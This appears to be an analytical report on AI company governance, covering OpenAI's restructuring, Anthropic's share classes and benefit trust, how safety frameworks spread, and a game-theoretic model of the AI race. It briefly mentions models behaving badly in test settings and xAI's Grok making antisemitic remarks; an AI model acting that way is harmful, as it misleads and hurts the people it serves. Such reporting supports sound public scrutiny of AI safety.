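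The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can require the company to hold back a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns. The foundation gave up the old caps on investors' profits, under which any excess would have gone to the non-profit.

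These are substantial powers on paper, but the foundation began with almost the same directors as the company it was supposed to supervise. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. To use these powers against the company, directors who sit on both boards would have to overrule their own decisions. The attorneys general look like the better safeguard, because they do not own shares in OpenAI or work for it and had already made it change its plans.

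### How Anthropic divides its votes

During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he told them it could not. Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI's structure from the inside and chose a different one for their own company. One of them, Dario Amodei, had written most of the charter that commits OpenAI to developing AI safely.

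Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with the stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status protects directors who give up profit for the mission but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance profit against the mission, and courts defer to directors who were informed and had no personal stake in the decision. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the legal form does not make directors answerable to the public or align their incentives with the public's interests.

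Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of shareholders that elects some of the directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust could choose one of the five directors in 2023, and that number was to rise in stages to three. The board later grew to seven. In April 2026 the company announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority.

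Anthropic then listed its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
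| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes "Class T directors" | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic listed on 19 November. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The closing price valued the outstanding shares at about $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13 billion shares, so the public offering was only about 7.5% of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the founders' Class A holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly an eighth of the company.

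The single Class F share turns that eighth into a majority of ordinary votes. It belongs to Founder LLC, a company in which each founder has one vote, so Amodei cannot direct it alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. Outside investors therefore have real influence only when the founders are divided. Neither new share issues nor the founders' promised gifts to charity dilute their vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say.

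### The seventh seat

According to the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. The words "generally" and "authorised" both qualify that power.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director shortly before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and, loops inferred by elimination, Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so the majority it announced in April had lasted about a month, and it had elected only three of the six remaining directors. Under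 the rules then in force, the chief executive broke most ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but had not done so in five months.

The listing also attached a condition to that seat. The trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of those votes, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei and which the founders are expected to control. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on such a committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption allows Amodei,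 a founder, to help decide whether the trust gets its majority.

Days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, said that the trust chose four of the seven directors. The charter that loops examined gave it the same power. The listing therefore seems to have weakened the trust, although an unpublished voting agreement may already have limited its choice of directors. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist, asked whether the trust really elects a majority of the board and answered "Kinda", which is about right.

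### How the powers end

The founders could lose their extra votes. If fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, and Anthropic then takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. But five of the seven founders would have to leave before that countdown could start, which could easily take decades. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

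Class A shareholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Many companies once used this arrangement to fend off hostile takeovers. It would slow a buyer who wanted to abandon Anthropic's mission, but also shareholders who wanted to save it.

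The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, though its powers can change. Before the listing, converting it into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. The Standard reports that the prospectus covers what would happen if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit, but these allow so much discretion that they would probably not restrain a determined new owner for long.

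The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Two early trustees, Zachary Robinson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had close ties to effective altruism. At the time of the prospectus, four of the five seats were filled, and only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has an obvious link to the movement. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is a former managing director of GiveWell. Of the other three, Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

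These trustees' reputations do not depend on Anthropic, and they are less likely than their predecessors to share friends and funders with its founders. But none of them made a career in AI safety. If Anthropic's executives told them that a new model was safe enough to release, they would probably need outside advice to disagree. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

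### Can shareholders still overrule the trust?

Anthropic's original design included a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic did not publish how large that majority had to be, and critics worried that investors might be able to abolish the trust as soon as it became inconvenient.

loops found no such override in the charter in force before the listing and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After the prospectus appeared, Mowshowitz reported that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. So a power to override it still exists, and insiders hold it.

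It is uncertain whether outside investors also kept an override they could use without the founders. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. That makes such an override unlikely, though a special rule in the trust agreement could still provide one.

Moving this power from investors to insiders would make it much harder for Amazon or a pension fund to remove the trust over a safety measure that cut profits. But the trust also exists to check the founders, who now need only their own employees' votes to defeat it. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each person has pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. They may care more than most about the mission, but they may also be the most inclined to trust the founders.

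### The case for founder control

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports, and warns that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to bend to business or political pressure. That promise would be difficult for a chief executive to keep if shareholders could soon replace him.

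Anthropic's founders want to avoid a sale like Twitter's to Elon Musk. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Musk's offer was so far above Twitter's estimated value that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors could lawfully turn down such a bid, and the founders' votes make it harder for disappointed shareholders to punish the directors.

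The OpenAI crisis also gives some support to the case for founder control. OpenAI's outside directors had legal power but not the staff's loyalty. Anthropic's founders have both, so staff would be much less likely to revolt if the founders decided to delay a profitable model.

But the same votes would protect the founders if their goals changed, and legal scholars doubt that the trust could do much about it. Gadinis pointed out that the trust cannot decide what directors or managers do from day to day. If it disagrees with them, it has to remove directors, and it may not be able to remove a majority. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, questioned whether people inside Silicon Valley would recognise a failure, since so many sincerely believe their work benefits humanity. She expects the real test to come when public benefit gets expensive.

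The trust also has no clear overseer. The 2023 design let Anthropic, and large shareholders who had held their stock long enough, enforce the trust agreement, but the public has no such right. OpenAI's much criticised structure is better on oversight, because California and Delaware supervise its foundation, while no charity regulator supervises Anthropic.

### Who could remove a leader who went wrong

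If the trustees became convinced that Amodei had abandoned the mission, they could not dismiss him directly and would have to act through the board. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust has no power to remove the chief executive or any other employee, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either.

With all seven seats filled, a majority needs four votes. The trustees could count on three, because they can replace any of those three directors who refuse to act. The directors elected by the founders and other shareholders would probably give Amodei three votes. The seventh director would then decide the vote. If that person sided with Amodei, the trustees could not replace them without the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control. If the seat was empty, the vote would be tied and the motion presumably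 would fail. The trustees' best chance is to have an independent-minded seventh director in place long before any dispute begins.

If a vote to fire Amodei succeeded, he could still kehis seat on the board, because the founders' votes can re-elect him. The founders could also ask the employees to help them overrule the trust.

The other founders may be a stronger check than the trustees. The Amodei siblings have two of the seven votes in Founder LLC, so four of the remaining five founders could direct the Class F share against them. They could then replace the shareholder-elected directors and form a majority with the trust's three. These founders see the company from the inside and have worked with Amodei for years, so they may well notice that something is wrong before anyone else does. Staff would also be more likely to follow them than to follow outside trustees. But they would find the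 problem painful to admit, both because of those years together and because each has shares worth more than $20 billion at the listing price.

Ordinary shareholders can do little except sell. Amazon and Google have no vote on most matters, but they can apply pressure in other ways. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic would still owe that money if a new leader stopped training models for a year.

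Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there too. Anthropic does have a financial advantage that OpenAI lacked. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before the listing, so investors could not threaten it with bankruptcy over a weekend. But it also has about 5,300 employees, many with valuable shares, and its rivals would all gladly hire them.

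## Getting rival companies to adopt safety measures

In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Holden Karnofsky explained how he thinks Anthropic can change what its rivals do. He warned that his ties to the company meant he was not neutral, but outsiders can still check much of his argument by seeing whether rivals adopt safety measures too, as it implies they will.

### Karnofsky's three routes

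AI researchers call the staff, time and computing power that a company spends on precautions its "safety tax". A company that devotes far more to precautions than its rivals will probably fall behind, and the rivals will see no reason to follow its example. Karnofsky therefore wants Anthropic to do the expensive early work of trying out ideas that might make models safer, then finding and fixing the problems that arise in practice. If this succeeds, other companies can adopt the resulting precautions without losing ground. He compares this to solar power, which became competitive with coal only after a lot of subsidised research.

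One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to jailbreak a model (trick it into giving help it should refuse). Anthropic had to work hard to make the filters function at all, and even harder to make them cheap and practical.

Karnofsky thinks a company is much better placed to get rivals to adopt safety measures if it has the most powerful or most popular models. A university group could design a filter for dangerous requests, but without a widely used product to test it in, the group might not discover that the filter slows down every answer or blocks honest chemistry students. Rivals are also more likely to believe they can adopt a precaution and stay competitive if a company that is beating them already uses it.

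The most widely copied measure Karnofsky mentions is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nearly every developer now uses some version of it. He acknowledges that some people see it as a commercial innovation that had little to do with safety. If they are right, rivals would have wanted it anyway, and we can infer little from its popularity about how far a measure that only reduces risk would spread.

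His second route is the race to the top. Anthropic's chief executive describes the idea similarly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that the company set out to show that it could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies would compete on safety. Rivals competing for the same staff and customers may then come up with precautions that Anthropic never thought of.

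According to Karnofsky, many of Anthropic's best people are there because they want to take safety measures even when these put the company at a disadvantage. Their talent keeps the company competitive, which lets it keep taking those measures. This only works if the company stays near the frontier, because few ambitious researchers would leave a leading company for one that is no longer competing.

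Another part of the interview makes the recruiting argument look weaker. Karnofsky predicted that if Anthropic slowed down, some rivals would be delighted, partly because they could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier and win. If there are many such people, a rival can hire them and ignore the competition over safety. Recruiting can also gather cautious people at one company instead of making other companies more cautious. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, its remaining leaders had a new reason to look responsible but fewer colleagues arguing for caution.

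Customers probably exert even less pressure. A bank will pay for a model that keeps data private and doesn't embarrass the bank. It has much less reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a pandemic, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

The third route is to inform the world. Anthropic tests its models, monitors how people use them and publishes what it finds. For example, it built Clio to study trends in how people use Claude while protecting customers' privacy. Karnofsky also points to experiments in which AI models behaved badly in fairly realistic settings. This route depends least on rivals copying Anthropic, because governments, researchers and the public can act on such evidence even if no rival changes anything. But it needs a frontier company, because nobody else can see how the most capable models behave in heavy use.

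The company decides what to publish, and it may withhold alarming results because they could hurt its sales. An outside group with enough access could do much of the same work and would have less reason to withhold the results.

Karnofsky had doubted that a company could compete and still put safety first. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he had thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and behaving like everyone else. By 2025 he believed it was managing to compete while putting safety first, though he added that this might not last.

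### What happened to the cage-free pledges

Karnofsky's confidence in changing companies comes partly from the campaign for cage-free eggs. When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many activists were handing out vegan leaflets, protesting with fake blood or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Lewis Bollard, whom it hired to lead this work, favoured going directly to companies. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Once some had agreed, others followed quickly. Karnofsky said ten protesters could be enough, because the change would cost a company less than the bad publicity.

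He estimated that companies had kept about half of these pledges, "maybe more". Published counts differ mainly because they cover pledges with different deadlines. *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025) counted every pledge, including those not yet due. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported a count by an alliance of campaign groups, which covered only pledges due by the end of 2024. *Tactics In Practice* (Polanco, 2026) gave a later figure that also included pledges due in 2025.

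| Source | Pledges covered | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bollard and Buckland, June 2025 | All, from over 2,700 companies | About half (over 1,400 companies) |
| Food Processing, August 2025 | Due by the end of 2024, from 1,147 companies | 92% |
| Polanco, February 2026 | Due by the end of 2025 | 64% |

Most companies had chosen 2025 as their deadline. The fall from 92% to 64% suggests that these companies did much worse than those with earlier deadlines, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same companies. The counts also rely on advocacy groups, which Faunalytics says monitor the pledges and publish report cards on them.

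The share of hens kept cage-free is better evidence of the campaigns' effect than the number of promises companies made. Over the decade to 2025, it rose from about 13% to 45% in the United States, from 44% to 62% in Europe and from 50% to 82% in Britain. Bollard and Buckland work for the campaigns' funder, but a change this large would be hard to dismiss. Some of the change is due to law rather than persuasion, since seven American states ban the sale of eggs from caged hens.

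The failures are just as useful for thinking about AI. Cage-free eggs cost American producers only 19 cents more per dozen, yet Walmart, Kroger and Target all backed out of their pledges. In Chicago, Target charged $1.70 more for its cheapest cage-free eggs than for its cheapest caged ones. In Michigan, which bans caged eggs, its cage-free eggs cost the same as caged eggs in Chicago. So a cheap measure can fail to spread when companies make more money by selling the safer or kinder product as a luxury.

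Companies also often failed to keep their promises where costs were higher or pressure was weaker. They had kept only 6% of their Better Chicken Commitments to use slower-growing breeds and give chickens raised for meat more space. Campaigners quoted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026) said that ten international companies had yet to confirm that they had met their global egg pledges in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America but 7% in Asia and Oceania, and said it would give up its global target.

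### Where the comparison with eggs fails

The campaigners did not run egg companies, so they never had to match a competitor's prices, raise money from investors or sell caged eggs to pay for the campaign. Their success is evidence for pressuring companies from outside, but it gives little support to founding one. The companies that signed were also mostly buyers of eggs, so a closer equivalent in AI would be large customers refusing to buy models from careless developers.

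Karnofsky acknowledges that the cases differ. AI companies are bigger than many food companies, he said, and probably more willing to ignore protesters. He also thinks that much more of the work in AI is deciding what to ask for and making it practical, which is why he likes being inside a company. That is a reasonable defence of his job, but it only covers developing new measures. Outsiders might still be better at getting rivals to adopt them.

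Persuading only some companies also achieves more for hens than for AI safety. A hen let out of a cage is better off even if other farms keep their cages, whereas someone who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. 80,000 Hours put this objection to Karnofsky, who replied that the better-behaved side usually wins when it has most of the resources. Criminals, for example, ignore rules that bind the police, but they don't bring down civilisation. If the most capable and widely used AI systems were reasonably safe, they could help detect and stop the dangerous ones.

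This reply is fairly convincing for AI systems that try to seize power and meet stronger systems defending against them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which Karnofsky himself gave as a possible case where a few attackers could beat many defenders. He also agreed that it would be a problem if the careless companies were level with or ahead of the careful ones.

### Why organisations grow alike

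*The Iron Cage Revisited*, an influential 1983 paper by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three causes that lead organisations in the same field to resemble one another.

- **Coercion.** Governments, or other organisations that a company depends on, demand a practice. A law can do this, and so can a large customer or a minister who makes it clear that a law will follow if companies do nothing.
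- **Imitation.** When managers are unsure what to do, they copy organisations that seem successful or respectable.
- **Professional norms.** People with the same training and contacts carry the same ideas of good practice into different workplaces.

Karnofsky's race to the top relies on another cause, competition for staff and customers, but the spread of cheap measures depends heavily on imitation. Each cause should produce different evidence. If companies are imitating the leader, they should follow it even when no government is asking them to. If governments are coercing them, they should act shortly before an official deadline. If professional norms are the cause, policies should be similar wherever the same advisers and former colleagues have worked.

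DiMaggio and Powell also argued that a practice can spread this way even if it doesn't work. A company may adopt a policy because respectable companies have one, and its managers may then carry on much as before. Counting adopters can therefore greatly overstate how much a leading company has changed its rivals' behavior.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best test so far of whether one company can get its rivals to adopt safety measures, because Anthropic published one first and others later did the same. A typical rule might require a company to make a model hard to jailbreak if it could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon.

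| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise governments that they will publish frameworks before the next summit, in France |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes a framework and xAI a draft, days before the French summit |
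| July 2026 | Five of nine leading companies have a framework |

The dates on which rival companies published their safety policies fit government pressure much better than admiration for Anthropic. OpenAI looks most like an imitator, since it followed Anthropic within three months and no law required it to act. But the British government had asked leading AI companies that autumn to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI had replied in October that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its policy four days before the Seoul promises, and Meta and xAI published theirs just before the French deadline.

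Karnofsky said that he worked on the idea in 2023 with Paul Christiano and with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so it did not come from Anthropic alone. They had noticed that AI companies wanted to look responsible, and tried to design something useful that the companies might adopt. Karnofsky and Christiano both had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, so people with contacts at several companies were promoting the same idea, which is how DiMaggio and Powell expected professional norms to spread.

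Anthropic probably still made a difference. It showed that a company under commercial pressure would accept such a policy, and gave others a finished text to work from. METR might have found another company to go first, but perhaps later and with a vaguer policy. Anthropic seems to deserve credit for speeding up the spread of frameworks and improving the early ones, but not for most of the adoption that followed.

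Adoption since then is even weaker evidence of imitation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found no framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral had both signed the Seoul promises two years earlier, so neither Anthropic's example nor a public promise to governments had been enough to get them to publish one.

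Some of the published frameworks also do little to bind the companies. The institute's reviewers found that xAI's procedures don't tie a dangerous test result to any decision about release, and that Meta's framework gives the board no power over release. A company can copy a rival's framework but leave out the part that might cost it money.

But a framework can change what a company does if staff use it to get resources. Karnofsky said that soon after Anthropic adopted its policy, the security team announced that it couldn't meet the requirements without more people, and got them. The policy also pushed Anthropic to finish its Constitutional Classifiers. He doubted that a busy company would have got through all the steps without it. Both examples come from Anthropic, where many staff already wanted the policy to succeed, so they are weak evidence of how a policy would work at xAI.

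Companies may also follow one another in backing away from safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and some cite competitors' actions.

### What the safety ratings show

The Future of Life Institute rates AI companies twice a year. It wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" by making the companies' safety practices easy to compare. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The table gives the overall grades, with scores out of 4.3, and the grades in three of the areas.

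| Company | Overall | Change since December 2025 | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | None | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Down | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | None | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Up | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | Down | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | None | D | D- | F |
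| xAI | F (0.65) | Down | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Down | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | New | D- | F | F |

The companies rated below Anthropic do not appear to be closing the gap, as they should be if it were pulling the whole industry up. Of the eight companies that the institute also rated in December 2025, only Meta improved its grade, and four did worse. Grades for existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing the worst outcomes, have hardly changed. Fortune (2025) reported that every company scored a D or an F in that category in December, and the same was true in July.

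The three leaders resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. They compete for many of the same researchers, so a race to the top may be working among them. Another explanation is that all three had founders who worried about AI's risks from the beginning. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Six months is a short time, and the July edition added two indicators, on military use and harmful incidents, which may have lowered some grades. The experts rely mainly on public information, so a secretive company can score badly even if its private practices are decent. Most importantly, the ratings can't show how rivals would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed; OpenAI, for example, might have received a D. The grades are evidence against the idea that Anthropic is improving safety at all its rivals, but it may still have kept a few from doing worse.

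Reputational pressure also works only on companies that care about their reputation for safety. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which ranked last, responded that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and change. That is a fair objection for some safeguards, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework.

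xAI is a particularly awkward case for Karnofsky. 80,000 Hours reminded him that its Grok model had identified itself with Hitler and made antisemitic remarks in 2025, and that the company had carried on hiring despite the bad press. He answered that xAI did at least have a safety policy and took some measures, and that a world with uneven precautions could still be much safer than one with none. A year later, the institute's experts saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

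### Do costly measures spread?

The leading companies get their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. One reason is that publishing the instructions a company gives its model takes little effort, while preventing a very capable model from escaping human control may require years of research and perhaps a delayed release. Another is that nobody yet knows how to solve the hardest problems.

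Companies have also not taken some measures that they know how to carry out. The index found that no company had run human uplift trials on the main models it rated. These trials compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Each of these precautions would take time before a release or give outsiders some power over the company, which may discourage companies more than the expense does.

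Safeguards against biological weapons are the most encouraging exception. The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that several companies released models with stronger protections in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. Companies have to build and run these protections, and will sometimes turn away legitimate scientists as a result.

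Anthropic may have helped by developing usable filters and writing the risk into its framework early. But several companies' models were reaching the same dangerous level at about the same time, and no chief executive would want to be blamed for an epidemic. Karnofsky described Anthropic's own work on these weapons as neither very hard nor very expensive. The case therefore supports a modest version of his theory, that a safety measure can spread among the leading companies when it is not too hard or expensive and the danger is easy to picture. Not every company has followed, and the index gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities.

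Anthropic's leaders do not seem to expect imitation to achieve much more than this. When Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company, he asked governments to make the other frontier companies do the same. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Companies that meet that deadline will be obeying the government, whatever they think of Anthropic's example.

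## Whether joining the race makes it faster

Anthropic can set an example for its rivals only while it competes with them, and competing may do more harm than the example does good. A safety-minded company hires researchers who might otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work. It also attracts investment and gives every other company one more rival to worry about. This harm is c in the formula for a leader's value. People who think the whole strategy is a mistake usually think c is very large.

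The extra people drawn into capabilities work may do the most harm. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and that they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Samin is a harsh critic of the company and gives no source for the number. But Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Wiblin that some people do work on capabilities for the sake of safety, and that AI would advance more slowly without them.

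### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of how competition leads AI developers to neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and whether it causes a disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The letters for the model's five variables are unrelated to those in the formula for a leader's value.

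- n is the number of teams.
- x is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ.
- μ is the importance of capability. When it is low, a team gains a lot by taking risks.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

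Each team's score is x − s, so precautions slow a team down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choices.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both have chosen safety level s, and one considers reducing it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it and a loss s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing gains it se, and the expected benefit of the cut is εse/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting when benefit and cost are equal:

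se/μ = 1/2, so **s = μ/2e**

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected score would be 0.5 instead of 0.25.

With n teams, the result becomes s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

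| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding a third team increases the danger in every column, and lowering enmity reduces it. Knowledge is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up. If every team also knows how strong the others are, the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind, but can keep them when it is far ahead. That is why, at low enmity, it is safer for teams to know each other's strength than to know only their own.

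Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

A newcomer could offset the risk it adds by making the race friendlier. In the case where nobody knows any team's capability, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%, and enmity among all three would have to fall from 1 to about 0.67 to bring the risk back to 50%. Anthropic did not begin on friendly terms with OpenAI, which its founders had left after falling out with its leaders. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge.

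The model leaves out a lot that matters for Anthropic. It doesn't represent time, so it covers how many precautions the winner skips but not how soon the race ends. It assumes that every team has the same enmity and knows exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, so no team can be more careful than another out of conviction. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and never spread to rivals, which rules out Karnofsky's hope of making them easy enough to copy. The model explains why a well-meaning newcomer can do harm, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic has done any.

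### When leaving the race would help

Whether a careful company should leave the race depends on how its rivals would respond. The payoffs below are invented. In each cell, the first number is the careful company's payoff and the second is its rival's. The careful company wants what is best for the world.

Suppose that the rival is also afraid of a disaster and would gladly slow down if it had company.

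| | Willing rival slows | Willing rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Careful firm races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The rival does better by matching the careful firm. It gets 1 instead of 0 by racing if the careful firm races, and 4 instead of 3 by slowing if the careful firm clearly slows down. If both are racing, both keep getting 1 until one of them slows down first, so leaving the race helps a great deal.

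Small changes to the payoffs can remove this benefit. Suppose a firm that races while the other slows gets 5 instead of 3. Both firms still prefer slowing together to racing together, but each now does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. Going first no longer works, and the firms need an enforceable agreement.

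Now suppose that the rival thinks the danger is exaggerated.

| | Determined rival slows | Determined rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm slows | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| Careful firm races | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |

This rival always races, and its payoff is highest when the careful firm leaves. Leaving only lowers the careful firm's own payoff from 1 to 0.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the world is better off when a careful company races against a careless one than when the careless one is alone. If the careful company mainly makes its rival hurry, its payoff from racing could be −1. In that case, the careful company should leave the race even though its rival never would. A rival's determination to race is therefore not enough to justify competing with it.

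### Would rivals really race regardless?

Karnofsky thinks AI companies are like the determined rival. He told Wiblin that the usual picture, in which everyone wishes they could slow down, explains "almost nothing" about the problem. He said too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks, and a few may not care. He guessed that some would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business ever.

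He then imagined that everyone who shares his concern stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to move more slowly, other things being equal, but thought staying away would do more harm than good.

Karnofsky didn't say how many months "slightly" meant, but the length of the delay matters. By September 2026 Amodei believed that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if developers used it well, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. A mass withdrawal that delayed AI by a year would therefore provide time that Amodei himself considers valuable, but that time would help less if only careless companies were left to use it.

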